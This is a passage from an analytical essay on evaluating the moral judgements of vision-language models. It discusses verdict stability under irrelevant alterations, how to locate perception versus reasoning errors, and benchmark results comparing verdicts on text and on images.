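So every flip rate depends on at least a minimal moral theory about which alterations matter. Nobody disputes that lighting and spelling are morally irrelevant, so flip rates for those alterations are secure. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check that their added details were morally irrelevant, and after 30 cases the two agreed almost completely. Their agreement is good evidence that testers can find many undisputed alterations, though the two experts may share a moral outlook. For disputed alterations, the tester can report a separate rate and state which moral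 view would count the flips as failures.

### Kinds of stability

A model's verdicts can stay the same under one kind of irrelevant change but not under another. The five kinds that matter most for a VLM are running the same prompt again, rewording it, translating it, placing it in a long conversation, and presenting the case as a picture instead of in words.

The simplest test of stability is to repeat the same question. Liu and colleagues removed this source of variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of words, to zero. Many products use a higher setting, so the same question may get different answers when it is asked again. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four small text-only models every question ten times. One set of questions was a psychological questionnaire with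 40 short portraits of people, and the model rated how much it resembled each one on a six-point scale. The other set had 1,613 scenarios, each with a choice between two actions that serve different values. They counted a question as a flip unless all ten answers agreed.

GLM4-9B changed its answers to all 40 questionnaire items but to none of the scenarios. Mistral-7B changed almost none of its answers on either task. Llama-3-8B changed 77.5 per cent of its questionnaire answers and 29.3 per cent of its choices of action in the scenarios, and Qwen2.5-7B changed 52.5 and 27 per cent. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options explains much of the gap between the two tasks, since even a small shift from 4 to 5 on a scale counts as a changed answer.

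The ten-run rule is also strict. A model that gives its usual answer 95 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of deviating at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but only a 14 per cent chance in three. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore comparable only after correcting for the number of runs. Testers also can't rely on a model's stated confidence, which was only weakly related to its actual consistency.

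A model that gives the same answers when a questionnaire is repeated may still change them when the prompt is reworded. Mistral-7B never changed an answer on the repeated questionnaire, but it kept only about 21 per cent of its answers when Du and colleagues made small changes to the prompt. Such changes can also expose a pattern unrelated to values. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two options, Llama-3-8B kept its choice of action in only 36 per cent of cases, because it tended to pick whichever option came second. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing from a list, Mistral-7B took a consistent stance on just 10 per cent of the questionnaire items, though some of the inconsistency came from replies that merely repeated the question.

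These models had seven to nine billion parameters, which was already small when the study appeared. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested larger models, namely GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. They first ran every dilemma three times unchanged. The share of dilemmas on which a model's three verdicts were not unanimous ranged from 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 13.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3. They treat this as a noise floor, the amount of change to expect when the input stays the same. Small surface edits then changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which they regard as largely noise.

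That comparison somewhat favours the models, because the floor counts a dilemma if any of three runs disagrees, while the edited version was run only once and compared with the majority verdict. A single rerun would disagree with the majority less often than the floor suggests, so the surface edits probably had some effect. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3 per cent of its verdicts after surface edits, nearly twice its floor.

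Retelling the quarrel from a different point of view changed far more verdicts, 24.3 per cent. Some of this may not be instability, because people often discount a narrator's account of their own quarrel, and a third-person version removes the reason to do so. The effect of the instructions is harder to justify. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unedited dilemmas. When the researchers removed the instructions and let the models reply freely, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. A model may therefore be harsher on the narrator when told to give a verdict than when replying freely, so testing it in one setting doesn't show how it will behave in the other.

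Another kind of irrelevant change adds unrelated material before the case but leaves the case itself unchanged. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) adapted situationist experiments on people by giving models a short story, such as one about a foul smell, before an unrelated moral choice. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would make the rule-following choice by more than 30 per cent on average, even where the right choice was clear. For GPT-4.1, several of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

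Kilov and colleagues tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on stories from the same collection and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, with and without distractions, and measured how similar the lists were in meaning. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. A much weaker model scored about as low as the unrelated lists in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

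The two results are compatible, because the studies used different models and measured different things. A model might list the same considerations but weigh them differently. The similarity score also averages over all the features on a list. If a model dropped the approaching van from its list for the kerb case but kept the crying, the grip and the adult's duty of care, the score could stay high while the verdict reversed.

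*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) is the broadest early study, with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Its newest models were Llama 3 and GPT-4o, so it is now dated. It compares answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The researchers took the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers for each version of a question, found the distribution closest to all of them, and averaged their distances from it to get a score. A score of 0 means identical answers. With two options, a model that switched from certain support to certain opposition would score about 0.46.

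Moore and colleagues found the large models fairly consistent, and at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions. On related questions within a topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and the human participants 0.29 (lower is more consistent). Scores varied widely by topic, with Llama 3 at about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Some of the variation on euthanasia may be sensible, since a person can think it morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it. Models without fine-tuning were more consistent than the finished chat models. This may not count against fine-tuning, because a model that gave every answer a probability of one half would also score as perfectly consistent, much as the constant model does on flip rates.

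A reasoning model can read a story in one language and reason about it in another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports how often nine models changed their verdicts on Reddit dilemmas when one of these languages was switched between English and Chinese. Changing only the language of the story altered 12 to 28 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model, and changing only the language of the reasoning altered 12 to 32 per cent. If these models change their verdicts on identical reruns as often as those van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, chance explains some of these changes, but the highest rates are well above what chance would produce.

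A long conversation can affect a verdict through its length or through the arguments in it. Kilov and colleagues inserted an unrelated chat before the case, and the models still named much the same features. Du and colleagues had a second copy of the same model argue for the opposite choice for up to nine rounds. After one round, Llama-3-8B had changed its choice of action in 91.9 per cent of scenarios. An unrelated chat is clearly irrelevant to the kerb case, but an argument's relevance depends on whether it contains a good reason.

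Only a model that takes both text and images can be stable or unstable between the two. To test this, a researcher must present the same facts in words and in pictures, changing only the medium. Adding a picture to a typed case is a different experiment. Shaw and colleagues did this with two small VLMs, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, showing them a picture of garbage or of beautiful scenery before a typed dilemma. They found that the pictures had effects similar to those of the stories, but weaker.

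### Stable, correct and acceptable

Stability and correctness are different properties, but a model's instability can be used to calculate a minimum error rate. If two versions of a case deserve the same verdict and a model gives them different ones, at least one is wrong. A model that does this on 40 of 100 such pairs has therefore given at least 40 wrong verdicts out of 200, or 20 per cent. The calculation requires knowing that the alterations were irrelevant, but not which verdicts are wrong. The actual error rate may be higher, since even a model that gives matching verdicts on every pair may be wrong every time.

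The inference fails for borderline cases in which either verdict is defensible. Models flip their verdicts most often in these cases. In the Reddit dilemmas, edits changed 8.9 per cent of the verdicts that blamed only the other party, but 50.6 per cent of those that blamed everyone. Some of these changes may be no worse than a reasonable person's hesitation. A benchmark's flip rate also depends heavily on how many hard cases its builders included, and a developer can lower the rate by choosing easier ones.

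A stable and correct verdict may still be unacceptable to people who disagree with it. Suppose the adult at the kerb smacks the child's hand. Sweden has banned parents from hitting their children since 1979, while American states still allow it within limits. A model that condemned the smack in every picture and under every wording would be completely stable. Many Swedish parents would probably agree with it, but many American parents would object to a moderation system that treated their photographs as evidence of abuse. Even if the model is right about smacking and these American parents are wrong, that gives them no reason to accept its authority over their posts.

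The best answer to whether smacking is acceptable may not be a firm verdict. The model could answer that people disagree, or it could apply the law of the place where the picture was taken. Applying local law would produce different verdicts on identical pictures from Stockholm and Texas. Whether that counts as instability depends on whether local law is morally relevant.

### What a clean test result shows

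Suppose that a tester tries a model on 1,264 irrelevant alterations and finds no flips. The true flip rate need not be zero, because a model with a low rate could get through the test by luck. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no flips in 1,264 cases is (1 − *p*)¹²⁶⁴. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open at the usual 95 per cent level:

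*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1264) ≈ 0.0024

The upper limit on the flip rate is about 0.24 per cent, or 2,400 flips per million cases. When no test case fails, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit. The real rate may be much lower, but the test can't establish that. The tester would need about three million cases without a failure to lower the limit to one flip per million. A moderation company that processes a million photographs a day would have to plan for the possibility of 2,400 unwarranted verdicts daily, even if every test photograph had passed.

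The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but in benchmarks they often aren't. The 1,264 cases might consist of 158 scenes, each altered in eight ways. If a model that handles one alteration well tends to handle all eight well, the test provides little more information than 158 independent cases would, and the limit rises to about 1.9 per cent, or 19,000 per million.

The limit also holds only if the tested cases and future cases come from the same population. A test on typed dilemmas in which the verdict never changed sets no limit on how often it will change for photographs, and a test on well-lit photographs sets none for blurred images from a doorbell camera. The limit doesn't apply when a user is trying to obtain a different verdict, because the user can upload edited versions of one photograph until the model changes its verdict.

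## Misreading a picture and misjudging it

A flip rate does not show why the verdicts changed. Suppose the kerb photograph shows a van close behind the child, and the model still answers that the adult is acting wrongly. The model may have made this error because it did not detect the van, because it detected the van but treated it as irrelevant background, or because it counted the danger but gave more weight to the child's distress.

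Only the second and third errors are evidence about the model's values, since a bad verdict doesn't count against a value if the model misread the scene. Asking one extra question for each step can help locate the fault.

| Step | Extra question | Answer that points to a fault here |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Which vehicles are in the picture, and where? | The model leaves out the van |
| Treating as relevant | Which things in the picture bear on whether the adult is acting wrongly? | The van appears in the first answer but not in this one |
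| Weighing | A van is about to reach the child, and only the grip keeps the child off the road. Is the grip wrong? | The model still answers "morally wrong" |

The third question states the fact and why it matters, so the model can no longer fail by missing the van or ignoring it.

The tester should ask each question in a fresh conversation, because asking about vehicles just before the verdict draws the model's attention to the van, and asking just afterwards may lead it to defend the answer it already gave. It also helps to ask the question about vehicles with a copy of the photograph that has the van edited out. If the model reports a van in both versions, its answer about the original is not evidence that it detected the van.

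If the van is outside the frame, missing it is not an error by the model. The best answer is then that the verdict depends on why the adult is holding the child. The model can't give that answer on a test that permits only "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong".

### Replacing the picture with a description

Another way to locate the fault is to replace the picture with a description and see whether the answer improves. *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with generated images. The benchmark first appeared in December 2024 as M3oralBench. Its current version covers 27 models, the newest of which, such as GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, date from 2025.

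Yan and colleagues started from 116 short descriptions of moral violations, which psychologists had written for research on moral foundations theory. They used a version of the theory with a sixth foundation, liberty. GPT-4o wrote ten variants of each description with different people and places, which made 1,160 scenarios. An image generator drew the setting and the characters, and a speech bubble gave the main character's words. The benchmark has three tasks:

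- **Judgement.** The model decides whether the behaviour is morally wrong. Each picture appears twice, once with the original line in the bubble and once with an acceptable line.
- **Classification.** The model picks which of the six foundations the behaviour violates, or answers that it is not wrong.
- **Response.** The model takes the speaker's place and chooses between the two lines.

Each model answered every question five times, and its most frequent response counted as its answer. The scores below are the share of questions each model got right. The last column gives the overall score when a written description replaced the picture.

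| Model | Judgement | Classification | Response | Overall | Overall, description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.770 | 0.681 | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.728 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.695 | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.689 | 0.570 | 0.839 | 0.699 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-40B | 0.673 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.520 | 0.522 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-8B | 0.595 | 0.352 | 0.480 | 0.476 | 0.681 |
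| Random guessing | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.381 |

The older open model mPLUG-Owl2 did far better with descriptions, so it evidently had moral knowledge that it couldn't apply to the pictures. GPT-5 did slightly better with pictures. Yan and colleagues suggest that strong models gain useful context from the image.

They also classified each error as one of visual understanding if the model failed on the picture but succeeded on the description, or as one of moral reasoning if it failed on both. Larger and newer models in the same family made fewer visual understanding errors but almost as many moral reasoning errors. If this pattern holds for later models, a growing share of their mistakes about pictures will be moral reasoning errors.

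The "visual" category combines two different faults. A description that mentions the van informs the model that the van is there and also draws attention to it. If the model's answer improves with the description, the model may have missed the van in the picture, or it may have seen the van and ignored it.

Some of these errors may also be noise. Yan and colleagues attribute most of DeepSeek-VL2-40B's errors to vision, yet its overall scores with and without pictures are almost equal. With pictures, it got about 48 out of 100 questions wrong. If descriptions corrected more than half of those errors, they must also have made about as many right answers wrong, or the overall scores would differ more. Poor vision can't explain why some answers get worse without the picture. Yan and colleagues also report that several weak models tended to favour an option because of its position in the list.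 To count an error as visual, a tester should check that the description corrects it reliably, over several runs and with the options in a different order.

In the judgement task, the acceptable and unacceptable versions share the same picture and differ only in the words in the speech bubble, so a model could often succeed by reading the bubble and ignoring everything else. Reading printed words also requires vision, and a careful tester checks it separately, as Yang and colleagues did for their own test images. But a model that can read a speech bubble may still fail to recognise a dangerous road.

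In moral reasoning, GPT-5 scored 0.908 on fairness and 0.636 on sanctity, and most models did worst on sanctity. Yan and colleagues see a mismatch with people, who rated sanctity violations the most wrong on average in an earlier study. But that rating was 2.81 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.80 for fairness and 2.79 for care, so people rated the three about equally. The low scores also partly reflect how models classified violations, since they often labeled other kinds as care or fairness. If a person condemns the desecration of a grave because it hurts the mourners, the reason may be unexpected, but it doesn't show that the person lacks the value of sanctity.

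A model can read a scene correctly and still misjudge it. In one example, a man on a train says that he will take the seat next to a woman. Qwen3-VL-8B answered that this was not morally wrong, which matched the reference answer. The version trained to reason at length noted that the picture showed no aggression or harassment, but then speculated without evidence that the man might have a predatory motive, and condemned him. Reasoning models wrote more on the questions they got wrong, which may only mean that hard questions take longer. Overall, extended reasoning raised the score of InternVL3.5-8B from 0.564 to 0.622 and slightly lowered that of GLM-4.1V-9B.

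### Violations in words and violations in photographs

Testing whether models recognise wrongdoing in pictures requires cases where the picture itself shows the violation. *MORALISE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) includes such cases. The benchmark uses real photographs and has 2,481 image-text pairs on 13 moral topics. In "text-centric" pairs, the violation is in the words. In "image-centric" pairs, the model receives only the picture and the question. Each topic has at least 50 pairs of each type.

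Lin and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest from spring 2025. When asked only whether the behaviour was wrong, the three commercial models averaged 88.3 per cent and the 16 open ones 83.6 per cent. When the models had to name the main norm that the behaviour violated, the averages fell to 66.6 and 42.6 per cent. The next table breaks down this harder task by type of violation, showing the percentage of cases in which the model named a correct norm, averaged over the 13 topics.

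| Model | Violation in the text | Violation in the image |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.9 | 63.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 76.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.5 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 65.8 |

All four models did worse on images, by anywhere from under 3 points to almost 20. Lin and colleagues also report worse results on images for plain verdicts, but their published breakdown can't show how much worse, because it gives the same figures for the open models under both types.

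The gap doesn't measure the effect of the medium alone, since the photographs and the texts present different cases. For o4-mini, it is widest on reciprocity, the norm of returning favours, where the model named a correct norm in 94 per cent of the text cases and 34 per cent of the image cases. On liberty the rates were almost equal (70 per cent with text and 71 with images), and on sanctity the model did better with images (63 per cent, against 51 with text). Each topic has only a few dozen cases, so small differences may be chance, but a fall of 60 points is not. A likely reason for the fall is that failing to return a favour depends on an earlier favour, which a sentence can mention but a photograph usually can't show. Part of the gap may therefore come from what pictures leave out rather than from a fault in the model at any step.

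Lin and colleagues also removed the images from the text-centric cases, where the words already stated the violation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then scored higher, one by about 7 points and the other by about 12, while o4-mini's score hardly changed. The text gave the first two models every fact they needed, so a lack of facts can't explain why they scored lower with the images present. They seem to have given weight to visual details that didn't matter. Asking o4-mini to write out its reasoning helped little, raising its score on images by 1.5 points and lowering its score on text by 3.1.

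### What real and generated images can show

The photographs in MORALISE come from sites such as Pinterest and Reddit, and the annotators removed any that looked AI-generated. The photographs contain clutter, odd angles and half-hidden objects, so success on them is better evidence of how a model would perform in everyday content moderation than success on clean drawings. But when a model condemns one photograph and approves another, a tester can rarely tell why, because the two differ in many ways. Some of the photographs may also have been in the models' training data, along with the comments people posted under them.

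With generated images, a tester can produce the kerb scene with and without a van while keeping the adult, the child and the light almost the same. If the verdict changes, the van is probably the cause. But image generators introduce distortions and biases. A generator may draw cruel people with cruel faces, for instance, and a model could then base its verdict on the faces. Lin and colleagues regard the two kinds of benchmark as complementary. A tester would naturally use generated pairs to find the cause of an error, then check on photographs that the error occurs in practice.

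MORALISE had twelve annotators label each candidate pair and kept only the pairs on which at least ten agreed. The annotators were all graduate students or researchers in fields related to machine learning, with backgrounds in Asia, Europe and North America. As a check, eight outside volunteers answered from the same inputs as the models, and their majority answer matched the label 94.1 per cent of the time. The labels are therefore clear, but the benchmark leaves out disputed cases, so a model would probably do worse on ordinary photographs than its MORALISE score suggests.

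MM-MoralBench labels a scene wrong if it was built from a description of a violation, and labels the same scene acceptable if it has a harmless line instead. Three annotators voted on whether the picture and the line fitted the scenario. In the earlier study of people, 96.5 per cent of respondents judged the fairness violations wrong, but only 82.1 per cent judged the loyalty violations wrong. If a model judges some of the disloyal acts acceptable, the benchmark counts each such answer as an error, even though the model may be agreeing with nearly a fifth of the respondents.

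### Stable evidence with changing decisions

The extra questions in the kerb example rely on the model's account of what it saw and what mattered. If that account were a good guide to the decision, a model that kept naming the same evidence should usually keep the same verdict. *Stable Evidence, Unstable Decisions* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical images, where specialists can establish the right answer independently.

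The researchers used brain scans from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), each a stack of cross-sections called slices. Pathology had confirmed each diagnosis, and experts had marked the lesions, the areas of damaged or abnormal tissue. For every patient and type of scan, the researchers prepared several presentations that kept the lesion but varied the scale and the surrounding material. Four VLMs, including commercial, open and specialised medical ones, gave a diagnosis and reported which slices had influenced it.

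Across presentations that all contained the lesion, models changed their diagnosis in up to 75 per cent of cases, often while naming largely the same slices. When the researchers removed the lesion material altogether, the commercial models declined to give a diagnosis 63 to 99 per cent of the time. This suggests that whether they gave a diagnosis depended on the lesion, even though its presence did not determine which diagnosis they gave.

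*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) describes the same pattern. The slices that models reported stayed very consistent while their diagnoses changed. The models often switched from one definite diagnosis to another, not only to "unsure", and some changes corrected a wrong answer by chance. The paper also warns that the location a model reports may not be what caused its decision.

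The same design would work for a verdict on the adult at the kerb, although neither study concerns morality and a diagnosis is a different kind of answer. A tester could crop the photograph in several ways, keeping the van and the grip in every version, and ask each time for a verdict and the details behind it. If the model always cited the van but kept changing its verdict, it would be unlikely that it had failed to see the van. It might instead be weighing the danger inconsistently, or naming the van without using it to reach the verdict. The tester could distinguish these two possibilities by removing the van, since a model that really uses it should then judge differently. Asking the model more questions wouldn't distinguish them, because its answers would be more self-reports.

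### What captions leave out

A tester who replaces a picture with words also has to check how much of the picture's moral content the words preserve. Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) measured this in *Visual moral inference and communication*, using 2,941 photographs from an existing database. About 2,000 people had rated the photographs on a five-point scale from blameworthy to praiseworthy, and for their relevance to five moral foundations. An automatic service captioned each photograph.

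The researchers used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, to turn every photograph and caption into a vector. They then trained a simple statistical model (ridge regression) to predict people's ratings from the vectors, and tested it on photographs it had not been trained on. They did not ask a VLM for verdicts. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average rating every time.

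| Input | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Caption only (best text model) | 0.433 |
| Image in greyscale | 0.586 |
| Image in colour | 0.627 |
| Image and caption together | 0.632 |

The captions left out much of what makes people judge one photograph differently from another, and adding them to the image barely improved estimates of those judgements. For a picture of a soldier hugging a child, the caption was enough to link it to care, but the image gave a closer estimate of how strongly people made that link. So when a model judges a short caption differently from a picture, the reason may be that the caption left out something that mattered. A longer description would probably preserve more, but these results don't show how much it could preserve.

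However, a model can predict human ratings better without making better moral judgements. Removing the colour lowered the average R² by 0.04. Colour can convey morally relevant facts, such as blood or a uniform, but it also affects mood. If people rate a scene more harshly because it looks gloomy, a model that matches their ratings has learned to respond to a morally irrelevant feature. A tester who uses such ratings as the standard should therefore also check whether they stay the same when irrelevant features of the picture change.

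### Whether seeing and valuing can be separated

One objection is that the division into steps is artificial, because noticing what matters is part of having a value. A parent who cares about a child's safety looks at the road before the shop windows. Someone who never notices that others are humiliating a colleague lacks something morally, even if their eyesight is good. The hurried students who missed the man's need in the Good Samaritan study showed a lapse in compassion as well as perception. By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse a model that keeps missing vans by saying that it would have cared about them if it had seen them.

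Much of this is right, and the analysis allows for it by counting the second step as a matter of value. Models can detect something without treating it as relevant. Park and colleagues found that models often describe the visual context without making it critical to the verdict. The dispute is about the first step, where a failure can have a cause unrelated to values. When a low cap on the number of vectors merges the adult's hand and the child's arm into one block, the model may fail to detect the grip, whatever the question is about. A higher cap may fix this without any change to the model's weights.

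A tester can use this difference by asking about the van in a task with no moral content, such as counting vehicles. A model that also misses the van there has a perception problem. If it counts the van correctly but leaves it out whenever the question is about the adult's conduct, the failure depends on what the model is judging, so it counts as part of the model's values even though it looks like a perception error.

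This works well for vans but less well for menace or humiliation, which no purely neutral question can pick out. A model might correctly report the adult's posture, the distance between the two figures and the expression on the child's face, and still not recognise a threat. People could reasonably disagree about whether it had failed to see the threat or failed to judge it. A tester should record such errors as unlocated, so that the developer can't cite them as cases where the model's values were sound and only its vision failed.

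## The same dilemma in words and in pictures

A developer who wants a model to judge photographs well may hope to do all the moral training with text. An argument for this has four premises, the last of which often goes unstated:

1. A description can carry everything that matters morally in a picture.
2. The model can write such a description.
3. The model judges descriptions well.
4. The model judges a picture as it would judge its own description of that picture.

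If all four hold, moral training on text is enough. This is the reduction argument, because it reduces aligning a model that sees to aligning a model that reads. In the kerb case, a description would have to be able to convey the van and the reason for the grip, and the model would have to write that description. The model would also have to approve of the grip both when it reads the description and when it sees the photograph.

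A developer can avoid relying on the fourth premise by first turning the picture into a description and then having a language model judge only the description. In a workshop paper, *Is a Good Description Worth a Thousand Pictures?*, Memarian, Laleh and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement with GPT-4 and the open model LLaVA. GPT-4 made moral judgements virtually as well from descriptions as from pictures, and LLaVA did only a little worse.

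That result supports the first three premises for the pictures in the test. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, because a model can score equally well on pictures and descriptions while giving different verdicts on many cases. If it judges 80 out of 100 pictures correctly, and 80 out of 100 descriptions of them, its mistakes may be on different cases, and its verdicts could then differ on as many as 40 of the 100. Testing the fourth premise requires comparing the verdict on each picture with the verdict on its description.

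### Three versions of one dilemma

Yang and colleagues made that comparison in March 2026 with the Moral Dilemma Simulation, a program that generates matching written and pictorial versions of each dilemma. It has 23 basic dilemmas. The best known is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill the people ahead of it unless the agent diverts it to a track where it will kill someone else. Others involve a sinking lifeboat, a hiring decision and a friend who has cheated.

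The program can produce eight variants of each dilemma by switching three features on or off: whether the agent causes the harm directly, whether the harm is a means to the goal or a side effect, and whether the agent gains by acting. It also controls the characters' traits, including species, skin colour, gender, age, profession, wealth, health and education. It draws each scene in the style of a simple video game and prints the text of the dilemma in the same image.

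The researchers generated 84,240 samples in three sets:

- **Quantity** (2,105 samples). Only the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed changes, from 1:10 to 10:1, across nine dilemmas.
- **Single feature** (71,895 samples). One feature changes at a time, across all 23 dilemmas, with equal numbers of people on each side.
- **Interaction** (10,240 samples). The numbers, skin colour, gender and profession all vary together, in the trolley problem only.

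Each model faced a dilemma in three conditions. In the first it read a short text. In the second it read its own detailed description of the image, together with its own transcription of the printed words. In the third it received only the image. Every prompt ended by asking for a yes or a no. The design splits the total change between text and image into two parts:

image − short text = (own description − short text) + (image − own description)

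The first bracket is the context gap, the difference made by a longer and more detailed account of the dilemma. The second is the modality gap, the difference between giving the model that account and giving it the picture.

The six models were LLaVA-v1.6-34B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, LLaMA-3.2-90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. They date from 2024 and 2025, and the two commercial ones are the cheaper versions in their families.

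### How the decisions changed

With text, most of the models were more willing to act when acting would save more people. LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting was about 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, and about 0.6 when one would die to save ten. With images, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. Decisions based on the models' own descriptions were mostly close to those based on the short text, so the modality gap accounts for nearly all of the change from text to images.

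LLaVA-v1.6-34B changed even more, from a probability of acting near 0.1 with text to almost 1.0 with images. Yang and colleagues' own regression shows that LLaVA was insensitive to the number of lives at stake in all three conditions. The change is therefore not an extreme case of visual input overriding the weighing of lives, as they present it, because LLaVA had shown no ability to weigh lives with text either.

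The single-feature set shows how two of the switches affected decisions. Each number below is the amount the feature added to the log odds of acting, so a negative number means the feature discouraged action. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model and feature | Short text | Own description | Image | Context gap | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, harm as a means | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
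| GPT-4o-mini, harm as a means | not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 | – | +0.17 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, agent gains | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 | +0.12 | +0.51 |

To express the log odds as probabilities, suppose that a model would otherwise act half the time and that the feature is coded as absent or present. For LLaMA, making the harm a means to the goal would lower the probability of acting to 40 per cent with text but leave it at about 51 per cent with an image, so the effect disappears rather than reverses. For LLaVA, personal gain would lower the probability to 46 per cent with text but raise it to 61 per cent with an image, so the effect does reverse.

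The researchers name two exceptions, Gemini-2.5-flash and Qwen3-VL-32B. Gemini was about as sensitive to the number of lives with images as with text. Its response to personal gain was also steady, though more self-interested than that of the other models throughout. Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen model. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models may be less affected by the switch to images, and that training aimed at images could close the gap. The first suggestion rests on one pair of models, and the second is a guess about Gemini, whose training they did not examine.

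Gemini is also steady only on average, and a model can keep the same overall tendencies while changing its choice in particular cases. On the project's website, Yang and colleagues give an example in which Gemini chose to report a friend for cheating in an exam when it read the dilemma, but not when it saw the dilemma as an image.

Gemini's refusals are weaker evidence that pictures bypass safety filters than the paper's main text implies. The paper reports a "high refusal rate" with text and descriptions that falls to near zero with images. But Gemini almost never refused in any condition, after the researchers had turned off its adjustable safety filters. In the interaction set, it refused 0.55 per cent of the time with short text, 0.91 per cent with descriptions and 0.06 per cent with images, or roughly 56, 93 and 6 times in 10,240 cases. In the single-feature set, the rates were 1.06,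 1.03 and 0.51 per cent. Refusals fell with images in both sets, but by too little to account for large shifts in models' decisions.

### Which premise the gap damages

The modality gap counts against the fourth premise. These models often decided differently about a picture than about their own description of it, so good judgement on descriptions did not guarantee good judgement on images. The first premise held, but only because the researchers guaranteed it by printing the whole dilemma in each image. Ordinary photographs carry no such text, and the study of photographs and their captions found that short captions leave out much of a photograph's moral content.

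The context gap bears on the second and third premises. If a short text and a fuller description should lead to the same decision but don't, either the model changed the facts when it wrote the description or its judgement depends on how much text it reads.

A defender of the reduction argument can fall back on the two-step system. If a model judges its own descriptions better than it judges pictures, the developer can make it describe the picture first and then judge from the description alone. The figures for LLaMA suggest that this would remove 0.30 of the total shift of 0.48 between text and image, leaving 0.18. But when equal numbers of people were at risk on both sides, the models' decisions depended more on the characters' demographic features with descriptions than with short texts or images. The second step also depends entirely on the description, so if the first step leaves out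 the van, the second can't take it into account.

### Reading words and seeing scenes

It isn't clear how much of the modality gap comes from seeing a scene. In the image condition, the model had to read the text of the dilemma from the image as well as interpret the drawing, and either task could have affected its decision.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the models could read the printed words by asking them to transcribe the text. They report that every model's transcription was more than 95 per cent similar to the original, but their appendix gives lower figures for the interaction set, 84 per cent for LLaMA and 67 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. These lower figures include cases in which a model refused to transcribe. On the quantity set, all six models were above 95 per cent, so trouble reading the text is unlikely to explain LLaMA's flat response to the number of lives. However, a high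 similarity score doesn't rule out misread numbers, since transcribing 70 deaths as 7 changes only one character.

Even a model that transcribes the words in an image perfectly may use them differently when asked to decide. van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Same Content, Different Answers*, using images that contained only text. They took questions from tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics and gave each one to 15 models as typed text, as an image of black text on a white background, and as a mixture of the two. They counted only the questions that a model had transcribed perfectly. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six models in the Moral Dilemma Simulation, gave the same answer in all three forms 71.3 per cent of the time. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 84.4 per cent with typed questions and 77.0 per cent with the same questions as images.

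Presenting words as an image can therefore change a model's answers, even when the image contains nothing else. A loss of seven points is far smaller than LLaVA's swing from nearly always refusing to nearly always acting, but it could explain part of the smaller shifts. Telling models to transcribe the text before answering helped some and made others worse.

A detail of the Moral Dilemma Simulation supports the same conclusion. Its drawings show a character's species, skin colour, gender, age and profession, but they cannot show wealth, health or education, which appear only in the printed words. With images, the models' preferences shrank in nearly all of the categories, presumably including some of these three. Where a preference in one of those three shrank, the model cannot have been responding to how rich or educated a character looked. Either it made less use of words when they appeared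 in an image, or the drawing interfered with its use of them.

The conditions also differ in whether the model wrote an analysis before judging. The prompt for the description asked it to set out the dilemma's mechanism, its consequences and the moral conflict, so it already had a written analysis when it judged the description. With the image, it had to answer yes or no at once. Some of the picture's apparent effect may come from the lack of that analysis.

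Two extra conditions would separate these explanations. In one, the model would receive an image containing only the dilemma's text. In the other, it would receive an image of the scene, with the dilemma as typed text. A tester could also keep the image in the input while the model writes its analysis, then ask for the decision.

### Evidence from other tests

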